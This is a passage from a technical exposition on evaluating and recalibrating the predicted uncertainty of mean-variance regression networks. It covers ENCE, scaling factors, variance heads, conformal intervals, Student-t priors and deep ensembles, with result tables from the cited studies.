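| 2 and 10 (correct) | 2.92 | 68% | 95% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 7.2 for every trip | 3.39 | 76% | 93% | 0 | 7.2 |
| 0.67 and 3.3 (three times too small) | 5.82 | 26% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 and 2 (swapped) | 8.68 | 58% | 66% | 2.4 | 10.0 |

The average loss is lowest for the correct model, but you can't tell from a single value whether the mean or the variance is at fault. The loss is also nearly flat around its minimum, so predicted standard deviations that are 10% too small everywhere raise it by only 0.012.

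Coverage, the share of errors within one or two predicted standard deviations, is easy to compute, but uninformative variances can pass the check. The constant model, which predicts the overall mean and standard deviation for every trip, comes close in the table. It would have perfect coverage at every level if the durations of all trips together followed a Gaussian. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) drew the predicted standard deviations at random, then adjusted the predicted probabilities until they matched the observed frequencies on separate data. Coverage became almost perfect at every level, although the standard deviations were unrelated to the real noise. Correct variances can also fail the check. If rare large errors inflate the variance, far more than 68% of errors lie within one standard deviation.

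Levi and colleagues prefer to compare predicted and actual errors in bins. They sort the held-out examples by predicted deviation, split them into equal groups, and compare the root of the average predicted variance in each group with the group's RMSE. Their expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is the gap between the two, divided by the predicted value and averaged over the groups. The constant model has a perfect ENCE of 0, so they also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted deviations divided by their mean and is 0 for a constant model. Errors can still cancel within a bin. If a model predicts a deviation of 5 minutes for every trip in a group, but half of the trips have a deviation of 2 and half have one of 6.8, the group's RMSE is also about 5.

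The ENCE also depends on the number of bins. With Gaussian errors and 1,000 held-out examples, a perfect model has an ENCE of about 0.06 with ten bins and 0.11 with forty, because each bin's RMSE fluctuates by chance. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) shows that the ENCE of a nearly calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins, and advises comparing models only with identical bins. There is also no fixed ENCE value below which a model counts as calibrated. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) describes a test that computes the ENCE for several numbers of bins, fits a straight line to the ENCE as a function of the square root of that number, and checks whether the confidence interval for the intercept contains 0.

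Discarding the least certain predictions and measuring the error of the rest tests only how well the model ranks its predictions by uncertainty. In the table, the model with deviations three times too small therefore does as well as the correct one. Analysts often compare the result with the error left after discarding the predictions with the largest actual errors. Even ranking by the true deviations cannot give an error that low, because a trip with a large deviation sometimes ends close to its mean.

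Whether a recalibration method appears to work can depend on the measure used to check it. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) trained groups of five mean-variance networks on 16 real datasets and applied four recalibration methods. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one measure improved and another got worse. They then made artificial predictions with known errors and shrank the deviations by 10%. Most binned measures changed by at least the 3% that counted as detection, while the average loss and the CRPS generally changed by less. They recommend the ENCE and a criterion that combines the width and coverage of intervals.

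Their case against the CRPS is weaker than it looks. When they shrank the predicted means by 10%, the CRPS often improved, which they count as a mistake. But their artificial predictions were the targets plus noise, and shrinking a noisy prediction can make it more accurate. If the noise has standard deviation σ, shrinking changes the expected squared error from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01y², which is lower whenever the target y is within about 4.4σ of zero.

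### One factor for every variance

The commonest fault, variances that are too small everywhere, has a simple repair. Let k be the average of r²/v over the held-out examples, where r is the residual and v the predicted variance. If we multiply every variance by a constant c, the average held-out loss is

average of ½ ln(2πv) + ½ ln c + k/(2c).

Its derivative with respect to c is 1/(2c) − k/(2c²), which is zero at c = k. The best factor is therefore k, the held-out average of squared residual over variance, and using it lowers the loss by ½(k − 1 − ln k) per example. If k is 9, every predicted standard deviation triples and the loss falls by 2.9. This rescaling turns the third model in the table into the first. In the earlier linear example with 90 weights and 100 training examples, k would be 19 and the loss would fall by 7.5.

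If the network outputs the log variance, multiplying the variance by k means adding ln k to the output's constant term. This changes neither the predicted mean nor the ranking of the examples by variance. For the model with swapped deviations, k is 12.5, and rescaling lowers the loss from 8.68 to 4.18, still worse than the constant model's 3.39.

The factor k can be estimated from few held-out examples. If the scaled residuals are Gaussian, its relative standard error is √(2/n) for n examples, so 200 examples determine the deviations to within about 5%. But a few very overconfident predictions can badly distort the estimate. If one example in 1,000 has an error of 0.1 and a predicted deviation of 0.001, its ratio of squared error to predicted variance is 10,000. Even if the other variances are correct, k is then about 11, and rescaling makes the other deviations 3.3 times too large. Inspecting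 the largest ratios before averaging them guards against this.

Levi and colleagues proposed the method for regression by analogy with temperature scaling, which corrects the confidence of classifiers. The objective in their paper has a sign error. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) give the correct objective and the closed-form solution above in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*.

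Levi and colleagues tested the factor on a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. They trained the network on COCO, a general image collection. They then fitted one factor for each of the four box outputs on about 6,000 road scenes from the KITTI dataset and measured the ENCE on about 1,500 others. They compared the factor with isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing curve, here from predicted to observed probabilities.

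| Box output | ENCE before | ENCE with one factor | ENCE with isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The correction factors for the standard deviations were 1.1 to 1.2. By the formula above, rescaling by these factors lowers the average loss by less than 0.04, so the problem would have been hard to detect from the loss alone, although it is clear in the bins.

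Laves and colleagues found that the predicted variances were too small in four medical-imaging tasks, such as estimating a child's age from a hand scan. They also tried a more flexible recalibrator, a small neural network, but it tended to overfit the calibration data and did worse than the single scaling factor. They considered stopping training early, before the variances became too small, but this gave a less accurate mean.

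### Variance heads on a frozen network

Jordahn and colleagues use the held-out data to fit the variance function itself. Their method resembles Nix and Weigend's second phase, applied to deep networks and without the joint training that followed it in 1994. They first train an ordinary network on squared error and freeze it. They then attach one linear variance head to each of several layers. With z for the values that layer number l computes for an input x, and w for the head's weights, the head predicts

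v_l(x) = softplus(w_l · z_l(x)).

Each head is trained separately on the Gaussian loss, using only held-out examples. The final prediction is the plain average of the L resulting Gaussian densities, which all share the frozen mean:

p(y | x) = (1/L) × [N(y; m(x), v_1(x)) + … + N(y; m(x), v_L(x))].

The averaged distribution keeps the network's mean, and its variance is the average of the heads' variances. It has heavier tails than a Gaussian wherever the heads predict different variances.

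Averaging the densities also limits how much one bad head can raise the loss. The average is at least 1/L times the largest of the L densities, so the loss on any example is at most ln L (1.61 for five heads) above that of the best head for that example. For one molecular property in the experiments below, the head on the last layer had an average loss of 38.2 over three runs, while the other four heads had losses between −1.35 and −1.37. The averaged density had a loss of −1.48.

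### Why the last layer may be a poor source

Most networks attach the variance head to the last layer because the mean head is there. But training the mean on squared error does not reward that layer for keeping information that affects only the spread. This is why, in the earlier test with rotated digits, the faithful network retained less information about the digit than one trained with beta-NLL. Earlier layers are more likely to retain such information because they are closer to the input.

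The features may also retain the information in a form that a linear head can't use. A linear head predicts a variance that always increases with a single weighted sum of the features, so it can't represent a spread that grows in every direction away from a central region of feature space.

Jordahn and colleagues tried to tell the two explanations apart by replacing the linear head on the last layer with a small nonlinear network. On ten of their 13 targets, this network matched the best linear head on an earlier layer, so the last layer had usually kept the information. On two targets a gap remained, which is consistent with a loss of information. Linear heads on several layers are the safer choice, because the nonlinear heads failed badly without a well-chosen weight penalty.

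### The comparison with rescaled networks

Ten of the 13 targets described earlier come from QM9, a dataset of small molecules. The other three come from the UTKFace photographs and two tabular datasets, California Housing and Year (the release years of songs), with one target from each. For QM9, Jordahn and colleagues trained on 110,000 molecules, held out 10,000 and tested on about 10,400. They also used the held-out data to decide when to stop training, so their method needs no more data than the other methods.

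Every competing network received the one-factor rescaling, fitted on the same held-out data. Without it, the comparison would have been meaningless. On the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital in QM9, training with the ordinary Gaussian loss gave an average test loss of 281 before rescaling and −1.94 afterwards. By the formula above, a drop that large corresponds to predicted standard deviations about 24 times too small. The networks for the two tables barely needed rescaling, probably because their training stopped before they had fitted the training targets closely.

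The table gives the average test loss for six of the 13 targets.

| Target | Constant variance | Ordinary loss | Natural parameters | Beta-NLL | Faithful | Heads on each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.29 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| QM9, highest occupied orbital | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.91 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
| QM9, internal energy at 0 K | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.98 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
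| UTKFace, age | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California Housing | 0.663 | 0.546 | 0.596 | 0.434 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Year | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The averaged heads had the lowest loss on ten of the 13 targets. The margin was large on four related molecular energies, including the internal energy, and small on most of the others. On these four, the networks trained on both outputs together had learned a nearly constant spread, while the heads captured real variation.

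Beta-NLL won on the other three targets, by a clear margin on California Housing and a tiny one on Year. On polarisability, the frozen network predicted the mean poorly, and variance heads added afterwards cannot improve that prediction. The network's average absolute error was 0.077, compared with 0.044 under the ordinary loss, and it varied widely between runs.

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether a linear head needs far more held-out data than a single factor by reducing the held-out set for another of the four energies. With only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, the averaged heads still beat all the rescaled networks. At this size, the researchers replaced the weight penalty with early stopping, using a fifth of the 200 examples to choose the stopping point.

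Jordahn and colleagues tried a more flexible correction for the competing networks, replacing the single factor with isotonic regression from predicted variances to squared residuals, but this did not change the overall result. On UTKFace the isotonic regression overfitted, and the loss of the beta-NLL network rose from 3.32 to 6.57. On California Housing it lowered the loss of the ordinary network from 0.546 to 0.415, the best result of any method on that dataset.

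Fitting the heads also took only about one hour on an ordinary processor once the layer values had been saved, whereas training one network took about 16 hours on a graphics processor. This matters most for networks too large for most people to retrain, such as UMA and AllScAIP, which predict the energies of molecules and were trained on 100 million examples from the OMol25 dataset. Jordahn and colleagues fitted heads to each network on 10,000 held-out molecules, tested them on another 10,000, and repeated this with three separate samples. Retraining the networks was infeasible, so they mainly compared the heads with a constant variance. Two Bayesian methods applied to the last layer lowered the loss by at most 0.05 relative to the constant variance.

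| Network and measure | Constant variance | One head on all layers together | Average of heads on each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA, average loss | 0.290 | 2.07 | −1.36 |
| UMA, calibration error | 0.209 | 0.105 | 0.133 |
| AllScAIP, average loss | −0.354 | −1.59 | −1.94 |
| AllScAIP, calibration error | 0.186 | 0.025 | 0.053 |

For both networks, the averaged heads lowered the loss by about 1.6, so the predicted density at the observed energies was about five times higher (as a geometric mean). Some of this gain may come from the heavier tails of the averaged distribution. But for AllScAIP, the single head on all layers achieved most of the gain while also predicting a plain Gaussian, so the varying spread matters more there. When Jordahn and colleagues discarded the least certain predictions, the remaining error fell almost as fast as if they had discarded the predictions with the largest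 errors.

The single head on all layers had a lower calibration error than the average of heads for both networks and on all ten QM9 targets. However, the single head's loss was less reliable, and for UMA it was worse than that of a constant variance. It predicts a narrower spread that is usually about right, but when it is badly wrong, there are no other heads in an average to limit the loss.

On the energies, where their loss was best, the averaged heads were also worse at recognising unfamiliar molecules. Jordahn and colleagues measured the probability that a molecule from another dataset, Alchemy, receives a larger predicted variance than one from QM9. For the internal energy, this probability was 0.91 with the ordinary loss and 0.71 with the averaged heads, where 0.5 is chance. Held-out QM9 examples provide no evidence about errors on other kinds of molecule.

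### Conformal intervals

Rescaling by a single factor multiplies the predicted standard deviations by the value that suits Gaussian errors. Conformal prediction instead chooses the multiplier that gives an interval the intended coverage, whatever the distribution of the errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, apply it to networks trained on the Gaussian loss, whose predicted standard deviations they regard as unreliable because real targets are seldom Gaussian.

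For each of n held-out examples, the analyst divides the absolute residual by the predicted deviation d and sorts the results. For a permitted miss rate α, the multiplier q is the value at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The interval for a new input is

m ± q × d.

With 200 held-out examples and a miss rate of 5%, q is the 191st smallest scaled residual. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its scaled residual is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The interval therefore contains the target with probability 191/201, or 95.0%. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α, and if no two scaled residuals are equal, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

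This holds even if the mean is poor and the variances are wrong. In the earlier mixture, 1% of trips have a standard deviation of 40 minutes instead of 2, so the Gaussian 95% interval extends 8.8 minutes either side of the mean and contains 99% of trips. With many held-out examples, the conformal multiplier would be about 0.9 instead of 1.96, and the interval would extend 4.1 minutes either side and contain 95% of trips.

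The guarantee has three limits. It requires new data to resemble the held-out data. It holds only on average over possible held-out sets, and with 200 held-out examples the true coverage of one set of intervals varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. It also holds only on average over inputs. For the short and long trips above, an interval of 16.4 minutes either side of the mean contains 95% of all trips, but almost 100% of the short ones and only 90% of the long ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage at every input unless its intervals have infinite expected length.

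The predicted deviation can still improve coverage at individual inputs, but can't guarantee it. If the deviations of 2 and 10 minutes are correct, dividing the residuals by them gives 95% coverage for both kinds of trip. If the deviations are random numbers, overall coverage is still 95%, but the interval widths carry no information. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces this scaled residual to work from 2002. It remains a standard choice, and *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) also gives better coverage at individual inputs as the reason for using it.

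Jordahn and colleagues compared conformal intervals with their heads on the 13 targets. The table shows results for 95% intervals, with widths relative to those of constant-width conformal intervals. The last column gives each method's rank among nine methods by interval score, averaged over four coverage levels. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty proportional to how far the target fell outside the interval.

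| Method | Actual coverage | Mean width | Median width | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 94.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.1 |
| Conformal, scaled by the ordinary network's deviation | 94.7% | 1.11 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| Beta-NLL with one factor | 95.7% | 1.12 | 1.03 | 3.2 |
| Average of heads on each layer | 96.8% | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.6 |
| One head on all layers together | 93.2% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 2.0 |

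Only the conformal methods stayed close to the target coverage at every level. At 80%, the averaged heads covered 88.6%, because their heavy tails make the intervals too wide. Scaling by the predicted standard deviation made the typical conformal interval 15% narrower but increased the average width by 11%, because it widened the intervals for difficult inputs.

The two approaches can be combined, since any variance head can supply the deviation for a conformal interval. The conformal guarantee then needs another set of examples that neither the mean nor the variance head was fitted on, because residuals on the data used to fit the head are slightly too small relative to the predicted deviations. Small datasets may not have enough examples for this. Heskes avoided a permanent split by training each network on its own sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample leaves out about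 37% of the data, which can serve as held-out examples for that network.

Scaled intervals are symmetric, so they are a poor fit for skewed errors such as travel delays. Conformalised quantile regression replaces the mean and deviation with two predicted quantiles, for example the 2.5% and 97.5% points, and moves both ends outwards or inwards by the same amount until the intervals contain the required share of held-out data. Angelopoulos and Bates think this is often the best way to build intervals, especially when the required coverage is known in advance. A network trained this way does not predict a variance, so it cannot be used to calculate a likelihood or the weights for combining several readings.

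## Priors on the variance and Student-t predictions

Rescaling and conformal intervals correct the predicted variance after training. Another remedy changes the predicted distribution by having the network output a range of plausible variances for each input instead of one.

### Averaging over an unknown precision

Treat the precision λ at an input as unknown and give it a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities. Its shape a and rate b are network outputs alongside the mean m. The average precision is a/b, and the larger a is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around that average. The density of λ is

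p(λ) = bᵃ λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ) / Γ(a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. With r = y − m, the predicted density of a target is the Gaussian density averaged over λ:

p(y) = ∫ √(λ/2π) × exp(−λr²/2) × p(λ) dλ.

The two exponentials combine into exp(−λ(b + r²/2)), and the power of λ becomes a − ½. The integral of such a product is Γ(a + ½) / (b + r²/2)^(a+½), which gives

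p(y) = Γ(a + ½) / (Γ(a) √(2πb)) × (1 + r²/(2b))^(−(a+½)).

This is a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom and squared scale b/a. It looks like a Gaussian near its centre but has heavier tails, and it approaches a Gaussian as a grows. Its variance is b/(a − 1), which is finite only if a is above 1.

For a = b = 2, the distribution has four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1. The table compares it with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 1. The pull is the size of the gradient with respect to the mean.

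| Residual | Gaussian loss | Student-t loss | Gaussian pull | Student-t pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 3.93 | 3 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.13 | 10 | 0.48 |

For large errors, the Gaussian loss grows with the square of the error, while the Student-t loss grows only with its logarithm. In an earlier example, an error of 0.1 with a predicted standard deviation of 0.001 gave a Gaussian loss of 4,994. For the same error, a Student-t with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.001 gives a loss of 13.6.

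The pull on the mean is r(2a + 1)/(2b + r²). The factor multiplying r is the average precision given the residual, so an example with a surprisingly large error counts for less. But the heavy tails do not remove the imbalance that can stall the training of the mean, because when the residual equals the scale s, the pull is 1/s for any a. An example with a residual and scale of 0.1 still pulls ten times as hard as one where both are 1, exactly as under the Gaussian loss.

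### Two early versions

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a variational autoencoder in *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation*. This network compresses an input such as an image into a short code and reconstructs it with a decoder, which here is a mean-variance network. They attributed unstable training to the decoder's sensitivity to errors where its predicted variance is almost zero, and made training more robust by using a Student-t decoder.

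Detlefsen and colleagues brought the distribution to regression, where they were concerned with variances estimated from few examples. They combined it with three other changes:

- Each training batch contains groups of neighbouring inputs, so that the variance head sees several squared residuals from the same region. Dividing each example's loss by its chance of selection keeps the gradient unbiased.
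- The mean and the variance are updated in turn and never together.
- The variance moves towards a preset value as an input moves away from the training data.

On four UCI datasets, the grouped batches and the Student-t helped most. The full method had the best log-likelihood on 10 of 13 datasets, but some figures look doubtful. On Kin8nm, the log-likelihood was 2.49 with an RMSE of 0.12. A constant spread would give 0.70 at that RMSE, and no other study discussed here found a gain nearly that large from a varying spread on that dataset. On red wine, the log-likelihood was 1.21, so some of the predicted peaks must be narrower than the steps between scores.

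In *Variational Variance*, Andrew Stirn and David Knowles reran the method and found that it had a lower log-likelihood than an ordinary mean-variance network on all ten datasets. On images of clothing, its variance settled at the preset value of 10, although the pixels only ranged from 0 to 1. They were comparing it with their own method, and they stopped training where the score on the evaluation data was best. That stopping rule inflates every method's score, but the original advantage still did not reappear.

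### Why a Student-t can still collapse

If the network fits a target exactly, r = 0 and the only term of the Student-t loss that depends on b is ½ ln b, which has no lower limit. The gradient with respect to ln b is ½, the same as for the log-variance under the Gaussian loss, so the scale shrinks just as steadily. Detlefsen and colleagues say they are "not imposing a prior". Their gamma distribution is only another output, so it can concentrate on very large precisions.

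Heavy tails reduce the held-out loss that results from the collapse, which also makes the collapse harder to notice. A loss of 13.6 stands out far less than one of 4,994, though the predicted scale is a hundred times too small in both cases.

### A prior with a penalty

Stirn and Knowles kept the gamma distribution as an output and added a separate prior, which represents plausible precisions before the network sees any data. The loss for one example is

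½ [ln(2π) + ln b − ψ(a) + (a/b) r²] + KL(output ‖ prior).

The first part is the Gaussian loss averaged over the network's gamma distribution, where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from the prior. Predictions are still Student-t distributions.

Suppose the prior is a fixed gamma distribution with shape a₀ and rate b₀. The terms of the loss that contain b are then

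(a₀ + ½) ln b + a(b₀ + r²/2)/b,

and they are smallest when b/a = (2b₀ + r²)/(2a₀ + 1). Even with r = 0, the squared scale cannot go below 2b₀/(2a₀ + 1) at the minimum. Without the penalty, the best squared scale is r², which goes to zero with the residual.

For their regression tests, Stirn and Knowles used a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 0.001 on standardised targets, which keeps the scale above about 0.026 of the targets' standard deviation. The fixed prior therefore prevents collapse by acting as a smooth floor on the variance, but the modeller has to choose the height of that floor.

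Stirn and Knowles also note that a growing dataset never outweighs the prior, because every example adds its own penalty. At the minimum, a equals a₀ + ½ at every input, which is 1.5 for their values. The network therefore predicts a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, even if the noise is exactly Gaussian and examples are plentiful. The predicted variance is almost exactly right, but the wrong distribution shape adds about 0.10 to the average loss.

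Mixtures of gamma distributions are more flexible priors. The VBEM method uses 144 fixed components whose weights depend on the input, and a second version learns the components' parameters. The xVAMP method builds the mixture from the network's own gamma distributions at selected inputs. With xVAMP or the second version of VBEM, the loss no longer has a guaranteed floor. If every residual is zero, the learned prior can shrink along with the outputs, so the penalty stays small while the loss falls without limit. This is harder in practice because all inputs share the components.

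Stirn and Knowles also tested the loss without the penalty. The table shows some of their results for autoencoders on images of clothing. The last column gives the error of images drawn at random from the predicted distribution.

| Decoder | Log-likelihood | RMSE of the mean | RMSE of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2,154 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Student-t | 3,135 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Variational, no penalty | 2,146 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
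| Variational, fixed gamma prior | 1,202 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Variational, VBEM with learned components | 1,153 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The Student-t had the highest log-likelihood and the worst images. The penalty more than halved the errors but lowered the log-likelihood by nearly half.

The penalty also limits variances that are far too large. On the superconductor data, where the mean squared error was about 200, the ordinary Gaussian network overestimated the variance by 2 × 10¹³ on average, the plain Student-t by about 160,000, and VBEM with learned components by 10.

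### The 2022 comparison

Seitzer and colleagues compared these methods with beta-NLL, which weakens the influence of the predicted variance on the mean. The first two columns count the UCI datasets, out of 12, on which a method was best or statistically tied for best. The other columns give results on the two simulated robot tasks.

| Method | Ties, log-likelihood | Ties, RMSE | ObjectSlide, RMSE | ObjectSlide, log-likelihood | Fetch-PickAndPlace, RMSE | Fetch-PickAndPlace, log-likelihood |
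|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian | 3 | 5 | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| Beta-NLL, β = 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| Student-t | 10 | 5 | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.44 |
| xVAMP | 6 | 8 | 0.0118 | 10.58 | 0.00128 | 29.02 |
| VBEM, fixed components | 2 | 9 | 0.0039 | 3.79 | 0.00104 | 17.39 |
| VBEM, learned components | 8 | 9 | 0.0280 | 10.13 | 0.00118 | 28.62 |

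The plain Student-t had the best log-likelihood on both robot tasks, but its RMSE was 22% higher than beta-NLL's on Fetch-PickAndPlace and more than twice as high on ObjectSlide. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that keeping some uncertainty about the variance gives a better fit when the variance estimate is wrong. The Student-t does little to improve the mean because of the 1/s weighting.

VBEM with fixed components shows the opposite pattern because of its prior. The smallest squared scale its components favour is about 0.011 on standardised targets, or a scale of roughly 0.1. This keeps the predicted precisions from differing enough to distort the fit of the mean, so the method behaves much like squared error. But it also prevents the method from predicting high precision where the noise is small.

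The comparison does not test whether a Student-t resists collapse by itself, because Seitzer and colleagues kept their variance floor and held the degrees of freedom above 2. They also found that learned priors could improve the predicted mean on small datasets, probably by limiting overfitting. On the yacht dataset, which has 308 examples, VBEM with learned components had an RMSE of 0.65, against 1.22 for the ordinary Gaussian loss and 2.35 for beta-NLL.

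### Later results and the cost of the priors

Later in 2022, Stirn and colleagues confirmed that a Student-t network can still predict the mean poorly. On the standardised naval data, the RMSE was 0.521 for an ordinary Student-t network and 0.025 for a network trained on squared error alone. On the yacht data, the RMSEs were 0.677 and 0.023. VBEM with learned components reduced the RMSE to 0.048 on naval and 0.103 on yacht, still higher than the squared-error network's. Stirn and colleagues' faithful training also works with a Student-t, and again keeps the mean as accurate as that of the squared-error network.

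A plain Student-t adds almost no computation, because it needs one more output and its loss has a closed form. The variational loss with a single gamma prior also has a closed form. Mixture priors need more computation, because the penalty has to be estimated from random samples at every training step. Seitzer and colleagues used 20 samples per step. Training time roughly doubled for xVAMP, which needs a second pass through the network.

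Choosing the prior takes more effort than computing it. The choice of a fixed prior depends on the units of the targets, and a mixture prior also requires choosing the number of components. Stirn and Knowles found no prior that was best on every measure, and advise choosing one based on whether the likelihood, the mean, the variance or the random samples matter most.

### Outliers and doubt about the variance

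A Student-t can describe data that contain occasional large errors, such as a few journeys delayed by an accident. These outliers do not become rarer as the dataset grows, so the value of a should stay small however many examples there are. A plain Student-t fitted by maximum likelihood suits this case. If the errors are skewed, however, its centre is no longer the conditional mean, because large errors on one side count for less. The Gaussian loss still recovers the conditional mean.

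Heavy tails can also reflect uncertainty about the variance. Suppose the mean is known and the noise is Gaussian, but we have only four readings from which to estimate its variance. With a prior that carries almost no information, the prediction for a fifth reading is a Student-t with four degrees of freedom, and its 95% interval extends 2.78 scale units either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a Gaussian. With 100 readings, the figure is 1.98. Here a is half the number of readings, so the tails become lighter as readings accumulate.

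In the networks in this section, a doesn't measure the amount of evidence in this way. Maximum likelihood sets a from how irregular the training residuals are, and a network that has fitted a few targets too closely can output a large a. With the fixed prior, a is 1.5 at every well-fitted input, however many neighbours the input has. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) writes the variance as the product of b/a, which it calls aleatoric, and a/(a − 1), which it calls epistemic. Under the fixed prior, the epistemic factor would be 3 at every well-fitted input, so it can't measure how much the network has yet to learn.

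The results on the protein data also suggest that much of the Student-t's advantage comes from the shape of the errors. Its log-likelihood was −2.56, against −2.80 for the ordinary Gaussian loss, although its RMSE was higher (4.76 against 4.49). Scarce data is unlikely to explain the better log-likelihood, because this is the largest of the 12 UCI datasets, with 45,730 examples.

A penalty applied only at the training inputs also does not control the variance elsewhere. In a simple regression test by Segonne and colleagues, the variance outside the training data settled at an arbitrary level. To prevent this, they create artificial inputs by moving training inputs step by step towards regions where data are sparse. These inputs have no targets, so only the penalty applies to them, pulling the predicted precision towards the prior. Artificial inputs close to the edge of the data were enough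 to set the variance further out. The mean is fitted first, so the artificial inputs do not affect it. The method needs an estimate of the input density, and the variance it produces far from the data is the level chosen for the prior, not a measurement of the error there.

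## Adding the model's own uncertainty

Far from the training data, a prior sets the variance to a level the modeller chose in advance. Several networks fitted to the same data can instead be used to measure the model's uncertainty there, because their predicted means usually differ more where the data constrain them less. The variance of those means can be added to the predicted variance.

### What one variance head misses

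The Gaussian loss contains no term for inputs outside the training set. Suppose a network trained on trips of up to 20 km has learned that the standard deviation of travel time is 2 minutes, and we give it a trip of 80 km. The predicted mean and variance are both extrapolations, and nothing makes the variance grow with the error of the mean. The network may still predict a standard deviation of 2 minutes when its mean is off by 30 minutes.

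Heskes similarly objected in 1996 that estimating a mean and a variance this way assumes the network has enough data to find the correct mean. This is seldom true of small datasets, even close to the training inputs.

### The split of the total variance

Suppose M networks predict means m₁, …, m_M and variances v₁, …, v_M for the same input. If we pick one network at random and draw a target from its Gaussian, the result follows a mixture of M Gaussians, whose mean m* is the average of the predicted means. Network j's Gaussian has an average squared value of v_j + m_j², so the variance of the mixture is

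average of (v_j + m_j²) − m*².

The average of m_j² minus m*² is the variance of the predicted means, which gives

total variance = average of v_j + average of (m_j − m*)².

The first term estimates the data noise. The second, usually called disagreement, estimates the model uncertainty.

Suppose three networks predict means of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, each with a variance of 0.04. The average mean is 1.0, and the squared distances from it are 0.04, 0 and 0.04. The disagreement is the average of these distances, 0.027. The total variance is 0.04 + 0.027 = 0.067, so the standard deviation rises from 0.20 to 0.26. At an unfamiliar input, the means might be 0, 1 and 2, and the total variance would then be 0.71, although the data noise term is still 0.04.

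Analysts often, for convenience, replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. This works well for the first three networks, but when the means are 0, 1 and 2, the mixture has three separate peaks and a single Gaussian describes it badly.

### Dropout sampling

Bayesian methods express model uncertainty as a probability distribution over the network's weights given the data, called the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, approximated it with dropout, a training technique that switches off a random subset of units at each step. They left dropout on when making predictions and ran each image through the network 50 times. Each run gave a slightly different mean and variance, and they applied the formula above to these results.

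One of their tasks was to estimate depth from a single photograph. They trained on all, half or a quarter of the Make3D dataset, then tested on Make3D and on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. For depth they used a Laplace likelihood, which worked better than a Gaussian. The table gives averages over all pixels.

| Training data | Test data | Predicted data noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
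| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Disagreement fell as the training set grew and rose on the unfamiliar scenes. The predicted noise hardly changed with the amount of data and was slightly lower on the unfamiliar scenes than on the familiar ones, so a user who looked only at the variance head would have had no warning that those scenes were unfamiliar.

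The sizes of the two terms are less convincing. After training on all of Make3D, the model's error on that dataset was 3.87, or 15.0 when squared. If the variances are in the same units, their sum of 3.27 is only about a fifth of the squared error, which is far too small even for data like the training set.

Kendall and Gal also report that sampling can make prediction 50 times slower, while the variance output adds almost no computation. Another weakness is that the variation among samples depends on the dropout rate. If nobody tunes that rate to the data, the samples approximate a posterior poorly, because a posterior has to depend on the data.

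### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, made that last point about dropout and proposed a simpler method. They trained five mean-variance networks, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and combined their predictions as a mixture. Unlike Heskes, they trained every network on all the data, because resampling made their results worse.

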